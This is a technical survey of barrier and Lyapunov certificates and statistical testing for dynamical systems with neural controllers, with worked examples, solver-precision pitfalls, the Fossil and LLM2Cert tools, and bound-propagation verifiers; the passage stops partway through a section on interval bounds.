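# Formal certificates and statistical certification for learned and dynamical systems

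## Dynamical systems, certificates and the two kinds of guarantee

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a heated house or an aircraft on autopilot. Engineers often have to show that such a system will do no harm. They can prove it, usually by finding a certificate, which is a function of the system's state whose properties rule out every bad outcome. Or they can run the system on randomly chosen cases and use the results to calculate an upper limit on how often it could fail. Both methods have become harder since neural networks began to control such systems, because a trained network is a formula too large for anyone to read.

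### States, trajectories and closed loops

The state of a system is the list of numbers one needs to know now to work out what comes next. Lecture notes from Purdue University illustrate this with a capacitor, whose voltage depends on all the current that has ever flowed into it. Instead of storing that whole history, one keeps a summary that, together with the inputs, determines the future. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a model car on a race track, whose state has five entries: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate.

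Time moves in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A rule f, the dynamics, turns each state into the next one:

x(k+1) = f(x(k))

The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … from one starting state is called a trajectory. If no random disturbance acts on the system, the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

A car's next state also depends on the driver's input, u. A controller is a rule π that sets the input based on the state, u = π(x). If the car alone follows x(k+1) = g(x(k), u(k)), then the car and controller together follow x(k+1) = g(x(k), π(x(k))), which again has the form x(k+1) = f(x(k)). Control engineers call this combination a closed loop. A learned controller is typically a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions whose weights come from training on data. The definitions below still apply, but f now contains the entire network, so any proof about f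 must account for the network.

A much smaller system is enough to try the ideas on. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use this one as a benchmark, over a horizon of 100 steps:

x1(k+1) = x1(k) − 0.05·x2(k)

x2(k+1) = x2(k) + 0.05·(x1(k) − x2(k))

From the state (1, 0) the system moves to (1, 0.05), then to (0.9975, 0.0975). Its trajectories circle the origin anticlockwise, about 140 steps to a turn, and close in on it as they go. (One can read it as a closed loop whose controller has already disappeared into the numbers.)

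### Stability, safety and reach-while-avoid

An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = x*. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it. For example, when a hill slows a car on cruise control, the car's speed returns to the set value over the next few seconds. The region of attraction of x* is the set of states from which trajectories converge to x*.

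A system is safe if no trajectory from a given set of starting states ever enters a given set of unsafe states. For the model car, a state is unsafe if the car is off the track, or if its speed or turn rate is out of bounds. Wang and colleagues computed the largest set of states from which some choice of inputs keeps the car within these limits. At higher speeds, this set includes fewer positions near the track's edges, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

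Reach-while-avoid requires a system to enter a goal set at some step within the horizon and to stay out of the unsafe set. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that must reach a target region without hitting obstacles. In the definition that Rickard and colleagues use, the system must avoid the unsafe set for the whole horizon, so a vehicle that reaches the target and then hits an obstacle within the horizon has failed.

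### Barrier certificates

To check safety straight from the definition, one would have to follow every trajectory, and there are usually infinitely many starting states. A certificate, as Wang and colleagues explain, replaces this condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single states. (They add that the word carries no promise of an easy check, unlike in the theory of computational complexity.) A barrier certificate is a real-valued function B of the state that meets three conditions:

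- Start condition: B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- Unsafe condition: B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Step condition: B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state.

Safety follows by induction on k:

1. B(x(0)) ≤ 0, because x(0) is a starting state.
2. If B(x(k)) ≤ 0, then B(x(k+1)) = B(f(x(k))) ≤ B(x(k)) ≤ 0.
3. So B(x(k)) ≤ 0 for every k, and since B > 0 at every unsafe state, x(k) is never unsafe.

The benchmark system shows how little work this can take when the right function is at hand. Let the starting states be the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, let every state with x1 ≥ 1.2 be unsafe (these sets are chosen only for illustration), and try

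B(x) = x1² − x1·x2 + x2² − 1

On the square, the first three terms add up to at most 0.75, at the corner (0.5, −0.5), so B ≤ −0.25 throughout the square. Where x1 ≥ 1.2, they add up to at least 1.08, so B ≥ 0.08. For the step condition, substituting the dynamics and multiplying out shows that the three terms at f(x) add up to exactly 0.9525 times their sum at x. Since that sum is never negative, B cannot rise. Therefore, no trajectory that starts in the square ever reaches x1 ≥ 1.2.

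The exact conditions matter more for harder systems. The induction needs the step condition to hold wherever the trajectory goes, so checking it only on a bounded region also requires a proof that trajectories cannot leave that region. A discrete-time proof does not cover what happens between steps, and Wang and colleagues warn that this should be considered in practice when a computer samples a physical system at intervals. In continuous time, a trajectory must pass through B = 0 to get from negative to positive values, so *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) can require B to decrease only on that boundary. A discrete-time trajectory can jump across the boundary from well inside the region where B is negative, so the condition must be checked there too.

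The step condition is stricter than safety requires. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) requires only that a state below a chosen level of B never lead to a state at or above it, so B can rise and fall below that level. Samari and colleagues give a version for a limited horizon of T steps, in which B may grow by up to a constant c at each step, provided that T steps of such growth cannot take it from its highest value on the starting set to its lowest on the unsafe set. For example, if B is at most 0 on the starting set, at least 1 on the unsafe set, and grows by no more than 0.009 a step, then it is at most 0.9 after 100 steps, and the system is safe for that long. Rickard and colleagues also use limited-horizon certificates, but they impose the growth limit along trajectories from the starting set, while Samari and colleagues impose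 it at every state.

### Lyapunov functions

The same device works for stability, and is older there. A Lyapunov function V for an equilibrium x* meets these conditions:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V(f(x)) < V(x) at every other state.

V is like an energy that the system keeps losing. Along a trajectory, V falls at every step but cannot drop below zero, so it converges to a limit. If V and f are continuous and the trajectory stays in a closed and bounded region, that limit must be zero. Otherwise, the loss per step would have a positive minimum over all states in the region where V is at or above the limit, and repeated losses of at least that size would eventually push V below it. Since V tends to zero, the state tends to x*.

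For the benchmark system, whose equilibrium is the origin, V(x) = x1² − x1·x2 + x2² is a Lyapunov function. Its value falls by 4.75 per cent at every step, so after 100 steps it is less than 1 per cent of its initial value.

The conditions hold everywhere for few systems of practical interest. If they hold only on some region S, a trajectory might leave S before it converges. The theorem in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on checking learned controllers, therefore also requires S to be forward invariant, which means that trajectories that start in S stay in S. S then lies inside the region of attraction. S is usually chosen as the set of states where V is below some level, because V only decreases along trajectories and so none can leave this set.

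### A failed search proves nothing

The squared distance from the origin, x1² + x2², the more obvious candidate for the benchmark system, is not a Lyapunov function because it rises from 1 at (1, 0) to 1.0025 one step later, at (1, 0.05). Subtracting 1 from it doesn't give a barrier certificate either. Yet the system is stable, and safe for the sets above. The state (1, 0) is a counterexample to the candidate but not to safety, since the trajectory from it never reaches an unsafe state. Refuting safety requires a trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one.

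Samari and colleagues note that, in general, failing to find a valid certificate supports no conclusion about the system's safety. *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves a theorem that seems at first to contradict this, namely that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate. The construction uses the reachable states, which are those that some trajectory from the starting set visits. To meet the three conditions above, one can set B = 0 at reachable states and B = 1 at all others. Starting states are reachable, so the start condition holds. Unsafe states are unreachable because the system is safe, so B = 1 there. B cannot rise along a step, since the successor of a reachable state is reachable.

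So a certificate exists whenever the system is safe, but writing this one down requires knowing the reachable states, which would already show whether the system is safe. In practice, searches are limited to functions of a fixed form, such as polynomials up to some degree or neural networks of some size. They often use a counterexample-guided loop, which uses each violation to improve the next candidate. A safe system may have no certificate of the chosen form.

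### The two guarantees

A tester instead draws N starting states independently from a probability distribution, runs the system from each, and counts the failures. A formula (the binomial bound, in the simplest case) converts that count into a limit on the failure rate. The two methods produce claims of different forms.

| | Proof by certificate | Statistical certification |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Every trajectory from the starting set is safe. | With confidence 1−β over the sample, a new random trajectory fails with probability at most ε. |
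| In symbols | For all x(0) in the starting set and all k: x(k) is not unsafe. | Pᴺ{ P{new trajectory fails} ≤ ε } ≥ 1−β |
| What one needs | The dynamics f, or reliable bounds on them | N independent runs, drawn as the new trajectory will be |

The statistical claim contains two nested probabilities, which readers often confuse. The risk bound ε concerns the next trajectory, which has at most probability ε of failing when its case is drawn from the distribution. The second probability, β, concerns the sample the tester has already drawn. The N test cases may by chance have missed most of the dangerous starting states, so that the tester announces a bound that is too low. β limits the chance of such a misleading sample.

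Rickard and colleagues use β = 0.00001 in most of their experiments. With that value and ε = 0.01, if 100,000 teams each tested the same system using the same formula and their own random sample, on average at most one would publish a false bound. The other teams' bounds would be correct but would still allow up to 1 in 100 new trajectories to fail. The 99.999 per cent confidence describes the testing procedure, not the system's reliability. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips could have 100 failures on average even if the bound is correct.

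Testers choose a tiny β because it requires few extra samples. In the sample-size formula that Samari and colleagues give for certificates fitted to random samples, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β, so they consider even β = 10⁻¹⁰ practical. In general, ε weights each state by how likely the sampling distribution is to produce it, so a large region where samples rarely fall adds almost nothing to ε. Samari and colleagues describe ε as the fraction of the state space on which one tolerates violations, which is literally true only if the sampling distribution is uniform over the space.

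Probability can enter even when f is deterministic. Samari and colleagues distinguish two sources of randomness: noise that acts on the system while it runs, and the random choice of the data used to draw a conclusion. The benchmark system has no noise, so all the randomness in a statistical claim about it comes from the draw of starting states.

β can also remain after ε has gone. Samari and colleagues review methods that assume a known limit on how fast the certificate conditions can change from one state to a neighbouring one. With enough random samples, such methods can conclude that every trajectory is safe, with confidence 1−β. If the samples lie on a sufficiently fine regular grid, β disappears as well and the result is a proof. Without an assumption of this sort, no finite number of samples brings ε down to zero.

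A proof is the stronger claim because it implies a failure probability of zero under any distribution on the starting set. But if any part of the starting set, however small, leads to an unsafe state, no valid certificate exists for that set. Rickard and colleagues point out that their kind of guarantee still applies when part of the starting set violates the specification. Whether a small but positive ε is good enough depends on how serious a failure would be.

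### Who works on what

Research on certificates comes from control theory and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that programs and machines meet their specifications. Edwards and colleagues, for example, work in Oxford's computer science department and at a centre for systems and control in Delft. The research also increasingly overlaps with statistics. Rickard and colleagues fit a certificate to sampled trajectories and then bound the risk that it fails on a new trajectory.

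Random testing with stated confidence comes from statistics and suits product certification. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) is joint work by a software research centre, a university institute for machine learning and the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA. In it, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms compare the testing they want for AI products with the randomised trials that establish whether a drug works. They argue that nobody can predict analytically what a large model has learned, so any relevant measure of how the model relates to reality has to be statistical. They allow for verification in special cases, where someone can write the required behaviour as a formal specification. Staying between the track's edges can be specified this way, as a condition on a few of the car's five numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for noticing a pedestrian.

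## The case for proof: proposing a certificate and checking it everywhere

A certificate can prove that a learned system has a property even if nobody can predict analytically what the system has learned. The certificate may come from an engineer's hunch, a numerical optimiser, a neural network or a language model. If a trustworthy program then confirms its conditions at every state, the system has the property, however haphazard the search was. This is the best reply on behalf of proof to Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who want statistics to decide whether a learned system is acceptable because nobody can make that prediction for a large model.

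Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, point out that the program that proposes candidate certificates need not be sound, as long as the verifier is. A bad verifier can lead to a dangerous system being certified as safe, while a bad proposer only wastes time. Checking a candidate also tends to be easier than finding one, just as multiplying the factors of a very long number is easier than finding them.

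### Certificates by hand and by convex optimisation

For a long time, people proposed certificates themselves. Edwards and colleagues describe the classical method as hand-crafting an energy function from intuition and the physics of the system. For a pendulum with friction, mechanical energy is the natural first guess, because friction can only reduce it. It doesn't quite meet the strict condition, since the loss stops for an instant at the top of each swing, so one has to adjust the formula. Physical intuition helps much less when the closed loop contains a trained network.

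Sum-of-squares programming automated the search for systems whose dynamics are polynomials. It relies on the fact that a square is never negative. The Lyapunov function x1² − x1·x2 + x2² for the benchmark system, for example, equals

(x1 − 0.5·x2)² + 0.75·x2²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out, and it shows that the function is positive at every state except the origin. The function loses 4.75 per cent of its value at each step, so the decrease is also a sum of squares and is positive at every state except the origin.

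*Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (Devadze, Magron and Streif, 2020) explains how a computer finds such expressions. The method lists monomials in a vector v, here (x1, x2), and writes the polynomial as vᵀGv, where G is a symmetric matrix called a Gram matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such G has no negative eigenvalue. In the example, G has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5. To find an unknown V, the computer treats its coefficients as variables and looks for two Gram matrices, one for V and one for its rate of decrease. The equations linking the coefficients to the matrices are linear and the eigenvalue condition is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Such problems are called semidefinite programs, and standard software can solve them with up to a few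 thousand variables. If no certificate of a given degree exists, the search tries a higher degree.

The method can miss valid certificates because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Devadze and colleagues cite Hilbert's proof that the two properties are equivalent only for polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. The method also requires polynomial dynamics, which rules out most neural controllers.

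### When the solver is wrong

A more serious problem is that a semidefinite solver works with floating-point numbers, so its answer satisfies the equations only approximately. The error is often harmless, but it matters when a polynomial touches zero, as (x1 − x2)² = x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2² does wherever x1 = x2. If rounding turns the 2 into 2.000001, the polynomial is negative at (1, 1) and is no longer a sum of squares. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (Monniaux, 2009) shows that turning questions about polynomial inequalities into semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems of this kind, which numerical methods handle poorly.

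Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, has a small program for which an optimiser produced a bad result. The program starts with two numbers x1 and x2 that satisfy x1² + x2² ≤ 1.5². It then repeats two instructions forever: replace x1 by x1·x2, then replace x2 by −x1. The optimiser was to find a polynomial p that stays positive throughout, and it returned

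p = 1 + 2.46·x1² + 2.46·x2² − 0.0000005·x1⁴ − 2.46·x1²·x2² − 0.0000005·x2⁴

At the allowed starting point (1.05, 1.05), p is about 3.4. After four repetitions, the numbers are roughly −2.18 and 2.18, and p is about −31. Roux warns that numerical optimisation can silently give incorrect results like this.

*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists three ways to deal with a solver's limited precision: work out beforehand how much precision the solver needs, solve the problem with unlimited precision (which is practical only for small problems), or treat the numerical answer as a candidate and check it afterwards with an exact tool. The paper uses the third.

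Devadze and colleagues instead repair the numerical answer to make it exact. To show that a polynomial g is a sum of squares, their software first sets aside a reserve, a tiny multiple of the squared monomials, and uses the solver to decompose the rest into squares. It then calculates the solver's error in exact fractions and adds the reserve back. If the reserve outweighs the error, g is provably a sum of squares. If not, the software repeats the process at higher precision.

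The Lyapunov function above shows how this works. Take a reserve of 0.01·(x1² + x2²), which leaves 0.99·x1² − x1·x2 + 0.99·x2². Suppose a crude solver returns 0.99·(x1 − 0.505·x2)² + 0.7375·x2². This misses its target by −0.0001·x1·x2 + 0.00002525·x2². Adding the reserve to the error gives

0.01·x1² − 0.0001·x1·x2 + 0.01002525·x2²

The mixed term is far too small to outweigh the two squares, so this expression is a sum of squares, and the original function is too. The repair works only when g has some slack. The polynomial (x1 − x2)² has none, because it is zero along the line x1 = x2 and subtracting any reserve makes it negative there.

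A proof assistant can also check an exact certificate. Such a program accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Devadze and colleagues use the proof assistant Minlog, which has limited computing power, so outside software finds the squares and Minlog only verifies them. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) divides the work in the same way with the proof assistant Coq. Its method treats the solver's floating-point numbers as exact fractions, calculates the error polynomial, and weakens the claimed bound enough to cover the error. These steps are needed even when the solver reports that it has met its own error tolerance. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) notes that meeting such a tolerance does not guarantee that an exact certificate exists near the computed one.

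Peruffo and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, checking candidates afterwards, on eight safety problems. SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares program, found candidates for five of them. The exact solver Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another, and reached the 60-second time limit on the other three. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the candidates' coefficients, which had many decimal places and very different sizes. So even a correct numerical certificate may be of little use if its form makes it too hard to verify.

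### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Fossil, a tool by Edwards and colleagues, alternates between a learner, which trains a neural network to act as a certificate, and a verifier, which looks for a state where the network breaks a condition. The learner then uses any counterexamples the verifier finds to train the network further. The general method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

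The network takes a state as input and returns one number. It is tiny by machine-learning standards, with a single hidden layer of 4 to 16 neurons in most of the experiments. If each neuron squares its weighted sum of the inputs, the output is a quadratic polynomial. Other activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, allow functions that are not polynomials. For polynomial Lyapunov functions, Fossil keeps the last layer's weights positive, so the candidate is never negative and the learner has one fewer condition to learn.

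Training starts from randomly sampled states. For a barrier certificate B in continuous time, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory, the learner minimises the sum of

- the average of m(B(x)) over samples from the starting set,
- the average of m(−B(x)) over samples from the unsafe set,
- the average of m(dB/dt) over samples where B is close to zero.

The function m is increasing, so each average grows when samples violate the corresponding condition. The last average uses a band around B = 0 because a random sample almost never lands exactly on the boundary. If the system still needs a controller, Fossil trains a second network as the controller at the same time, and that network's output enters the loss through dB/dt.

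Low loss shows only that the candidate does well on the samples. The next step covers every other state too. Fossil first rounds the coefficients, since awkward decimals slow the check down, and then writes out what it would mean for the rounded candidate to fail:

(x is a starting state and B(x) > 0) or (x is unsafe and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and dB/dt ≥ 0)

It gives this formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. SMT solvers extend programs that handle only true-or-false variables, and some can reason about real numbers. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no state in the region breaks a condition, so the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, a state that makes the formula true. The rounding comes before the check, so it cannot invalidate the proof.

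In Peruffo and colleagues' version, the solver saves time by first looking for violations in the starting and unsafe sets. It checks the condition on the boundary B = 0 only if it finds none, because that check takes by far the longest.

A single counterexample gives the learner little information, and solvers are slow to produce more, so both groups sample random points around it. Because B is continuous, these nearby states probably violate the condition too. They also move points in the direction that increases the violation fastest, which takes almost no computation because the network's gradients are easy to calculate. They add all these states to the training set, retrain the learner, and send the new candidate to the verifier.

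### One round by hand

The benchmark system from Rickard and colleagues is small enough that a person can both propose a certificate and check it on paper. Each step maps x1 to x1 − 0.05·x2 and x2 to x2 + 0.05·(x1 − x2).

Suppose the learner is looking for a Lyapunov function with two hidden neurons that square their inputs, and starts with the squared distance V(x) = x1² + x2², the candidate that failed earlier. Substituting the dynamics gives the change in V over one step:

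0.0025·x1² − 0.005·x1·x2 − 0.095·x2²

The sign of this change depends only on the state's direction from the origin, and V falls in about 90 per cent of directions. A learner that tested ten states in random directions would have roughly one chance in three of finding no violation. The verifier instead searches all states other than the origin for one where V(x) ≤ 0 or V(f(x)) ≥ V(x), and can return the known counterexample, (1, 0).

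V also rises at the nearby points (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), though by less, and it falls at (1, 0.2). So the states where V rises lie in a narrow wedge around the x1 axis and in its mirror image on the other side of the origin.

The learner can use this to constrain any candidate V of the form a·x1² − b·x1·x2 + x2². Its value is a at (1, 0) and a − 0.05·b + 0.0025 at the next state, (1, 0.05), so V falls there only if b exceeds 0.05. The squared distance has b = 0, so changing a alone would never have helped. The learner has to raise b, which tilts the level curves of V.

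Suppose retraining arrives at

V(x) = 1.5·x1² − x1·x2 + x2²

which equals 1.25·x1² + (x2 − 0.5·x1)² and is therefore positive away from the origin. (In network terms, the neurons now calculate x1 and x2 − 0.5·x1, and the output weights are 1.25 and 1.) The change over one step is now

−0.0475·x1² − 0.0025·x1·x2 − 0.04625·x2²

The mixed term can be positive, but it is never larger than 0.00125·(x1² + x2²), which the other two terms easily outweigh. V therefore falls at every state except the origin, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" and the loop ends. V differs from x1² − x1·x2 + x2², which also works. A system that has one certificate usually has many, and the loop only needs to find one.

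### Exact answers and answers with a tolerance

Z3 could check this quadratic candidate, since it is exact on polynomials. Any counterexample it returns is real, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists. But it cannot handle sines, exponentials or hyperbolic tangents, which appear in many physical models and neural networks.

For those, Fossil uses dReal, which works to a small numerical tolerance δ. An "unsatisfiable" result from dReal is as conclusive as one from Z3, but its counterexamples are weaker, because the state it returns satisfies only a slightly loosened version of the formula. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 0.000001. Roughly speaking, if V falls by 0.0000005 at some state, the condition holds there, but dReal may report a violation.

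The errors are all false alarms, because loosening the description of a violation can add apparent violations but never hide a real one. A completed proof therefore holds whatever the tolerance. But a valid candidate that only narrowly meets its conditions may be rejected round after round, and then the loop may never finish. Peruffo and colleagues see some use in the false alarms, since training on them pushes the next candidate to meet its conditions by a wider margin.

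When dReal checks a Lyapunov function V, some states near the equilibrium look like violations, because V and its rate of decrease both shrink towards zero there and eventually fall within any fixed tolerance. Fossil therefore excludes a very small region around the equilibrium from the check. Edwards and colleagues call this common practice and note that it does not affect the level sets of V outside that region. However, the solver then proves slightly less than full stability, because it has not checked what trajectories do inside the region. The exclusion is unnecessary with Z3.

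### Avoid, arrive and remain

Edwards and colleagues build their certificates from three requirements: avoid an unsafe set, reach a goal, and stay in a final set. Together these cover seven properties.

| Property | Requirements | What the certificate proves |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | arrive, remain | Trajectories from some region around the equilibrium converge to it |
| Region of attraction | arrive, remain | Trajectories from a starting set chosen in advance converge to the equilibrium |
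| Safety | avoid | No trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set |
| Stable while avoid | all three | Trajectories converge to the equilibrium and never enter the unsafe set |
| Reach while avoid | arrive, avoid | Trajectories enter the goal in finite time and stay out of the unsafe set until then |
| Reach and stay while avoid | all three | As above, and trajectories eventually stay in the final set, having reached some goal region inside it |
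| Reach, avoid and remain | all three | The same, with both the goal and the final set chosen in advance |

Reach while avoid is weaker here than in Rickard and colleagues' definition, since a trajectory may leave the goal after reaching it and then enter the unsafe set. The certificate is a function V that is at most zero on the starting set and positive on the edge of the safe set, and that falls at a rate of at least γ wherever it is at most zero and the goal has not been reached. A trajectory cannot leave the safe set before reaching the goal, because V would have to rise above zero first. V also has a minimum value −M on the safe set, and it would fall below −M if the trajectory stayed outside the goal for longer than M/γ. The trajectory must therefore enter the goal within that time.

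For two of the combined properties, stable-while-avoid and reach-avoid-remain, Fossil looks for a pair of functions, because two simple functions are easier to find than a single one that could serve both purposes.

### How well the loop works

In 2023, Edwards and colleagues tested Fossil 2.0 on 26 benchmarks from the literature, some of which they had made harder. They ran each benchmark ten times with new random weights and samples, and counted a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within 25 rounds (100 for certificates made of two functions). Fossil succeeded in all ten runs on most benchmarks. Its lowest success rate was 50 per cent, on a region-of-attraction problem whose dynamics have no global polynomial Lyapunov function and whose starting set is in separate pieces. The average time for a successful run ranged from 0.16 to 52 seconds across the benchmarks.

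Fossil 2.0 solved two safety problems in every run, whereas Fossil 1.0 had succeeded in only 40 per cent of runs on one and 50 per cent on the other. On the harder problem, the average time fell from 102 to 14 seconds. Edwards and colleagues attribute the gains to a better loss function, better communication between learner and verifier, and general improvements to the software. A small change to the learner, an extra loss term that rewards motion towards the origin, also raised the success rate from 80 to 97 per cent on six problems that involved learning a controller.

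There is also some evidence that counterexamples save data. On a problem in which an aircraft must steer around an obstacle, Peruffo and colleagues needed 500 initial samples and about 20 seconds. An earlier method, which trained a network on evenly spread samples and checked it only at the end, used about two million samples and more than an hour. The times aren't entirely comparable, because they took the earlier method's checking time from its original paper, but that checking was done on much more powerful hardware than theirs.

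Edwards and colleagues' benchmarks are small systems, nearly all with two or three state variables. On the one with eight, 70 per cent of runs succeeded. The slowest successful run took 288 seconds, on a system with three state variables and three inputs. The check took almost all of that time, and training took a fraction of a second. Edwards and colleagues expect the check to get slower with more variables, because SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic scale poorly. For larger systems, they suggest other verifiers, such as programs that propagate bounds through a network layer by layer.

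The method is sound but not complete: the certificates it accepts are valid, but a failed run leaves the question open.

### A language model as the proposer

When only the check has to be trusted, the proposer can be as unreliable as a language model. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposes a formula for the certificate and, where the system needs one, a controller. The model also writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean.

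Their software turns each condition of the certificate into a separate statement to prove, then locks the candidate and the statements against changes. It first tests the candidate on about 5,000 sampled states to reject bad ones quickly. Each remaining statement goes either to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds, or to Lean. If the solvers run out of time, or dReal finds only a violation within its tolerance, the statement goes to Lean as well. The language model then writes a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it. Error messages go back to the model, which has up to six attempts in 15 minutes. The software also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or add axioms, so the model cannot assume what it should prove. If a candidate fails, the model receives the counterexample or the unfinished proof and proposes another. The limit for each system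 is five candidates and 40 minutes.

One of their examples has two state variables and the dynamics

dx1/dt = x2 + u0

dx2/dt = −0.3·x1 − 0.2·(1 + cos x1)·x2 − 0.1·x1³ + u1

Trajectories start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier B = 1 − x1² − x2² and the controller u0 = −x1/(1 + x1²), u1 = −x2/(1 + x2²). (Cao and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, so B is positive on the safe side.) The boundary B = 0 is the circle of radius 1, which contains all the starting states and is well away from the disc. SMT solvers quickly confirmed this and that the controller stays within its limits. The remaining condition was that B always rises on the boundary, so that trajectories turn back inwards. Z3 could not handle the cosine, dReal could not handle the unbounded region, and cvc5 timed out.

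Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof. Along trajectories, B changes at the rate

2·x1²/(1 + x1²) + 2·x2²/(1 + x2²) + (0.2·x1² − 1.4)·x1·x2 + 0.4·(1 + cos x1)·x2²

On the circle, neither x1² nor x2² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x1² + x2² = 1. The third is at least −0.7, because x1·x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the last is never negative. So B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary. This argument is easy to follow, but the solver had found no answer in its 30 seconds, probably because its input didn't indicate which inequalities to combine.

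For their main test, Cao and colleagues assembled 105 systems. They kept 80 from the literature after removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 233 published entries. They also extended 11 existing systems and built 14 new ones with five to ten state variables. They state every problem with its exact conditions and exclude no region around the equilibrium. The full method verified 81 systems, or 77 per cent. It did best on safety (45 of 54) and stability (21 of 26), and worst on finding a set that trajectories never leave (7 of 13).

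| Version of the method | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Feedback, SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Feedback, Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full method | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The verifiers complement each other. Cao and colleagues tested each one alone on the 81 successful certificates. SMT solvers confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. Lean confirmed 34 of those 40, but it averaged nearly ten minutes per confirmed certificate, compared with a few seconds for the solvers. The model needed informative error messages to repair most failed Lean proofs. Of 26 statements whose first proof had failed, it repaired one when given only the fact that the proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's raw messages, and 21 when the software sorted the errors and looked up relevant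 lemmas.

Of the 49 systems that Fossil 2.0 supports, it solved 8 and LLM2Cert solved 38. Five of Fossil's eight certificates passed again under the exact conditions. The older tools also solved two systems that LLM2Cert did not. Fossil has a near-perfect record on its own benchmarks, but Cao and colleagues chose the new set partly to include problems that suit solvers badly, so neither figure is much of a guide to how the tools would do on an engineer's next problem. Alessandro Abate co-wrote both papers, so the comparison does not come from a rival team.

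The language model may also have seen some of the published systems during training, perhaps along with their certificates. This would make the score on the literature problems a poor measure of how well the model finds new certificates, but it cannot make any of the 81 proofs wrong. The full method still verified 8 of the 14 new systems, which the model can't have seen in that form.

One has to trust a fairly small set of components: the SMT solvers, Lean's kernel, and the software that translates each problem into formulas. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean the general theorems showing that the certificate conditions imply stability or safety. The proofs apply to the equations as written and don't establish that those equations describe the real machine.

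LLM2Cert produced no readable candidate for six of the 24 systems it failed to verify. Ten runs ended when a call to the model for a Lean proof timed out or the overall time ran out, and most of the others ended with an invalid or unfinished proof. One failed because the model's provider limited the number of requests. In three of the 24 runs, the software had confirmed that the candidate broke a condition. A longer run may well find certificates for some of the 24 systems.

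## Proving certificates for neural network controllers by bounding their outputs

Fossil's certificates are tiny networks, but controllers and certificates for harder systems can have hundreds of neurons. For networks of that size, several groups replace the SMT solver with a verifier that calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a small region of states. The verifier checks that the bounds have the right sign, then repeats both steps for more regions until they cover every state that matters.

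### Why SMT solvers stall

Suppose the dynamics f, the controller π and the Lyapunov function V are all neural networks. The condition that V falls at every step is then

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

The left-hand side nests three networks inside one another, and every neuron adds a nonlinear term. A common type of neuron calculates relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each such neuron gives the solver two cases, so 128 of them give up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations. To finish, the solver has to rule out enormous groups of combinations at once.

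Smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent avoid the two cases, but Z3 cannot handle them, so dReal is the remaining option. dReal also divides the state region into boxes and tries to rule out each one. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that dReal uses only the ranges of values on a box, not their slopes, and runs only on ordinary processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* similarly attributes the poor scaling of SMT solvers to their limited ability to use graphics cards, which do thousands of calculations at once.

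### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Take relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1. This is the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic bounds each part of an expression separately and then combines the results, so it does not account for parts that depend on the same variable. For x in [−1, 1], relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [0, 2]. But the sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

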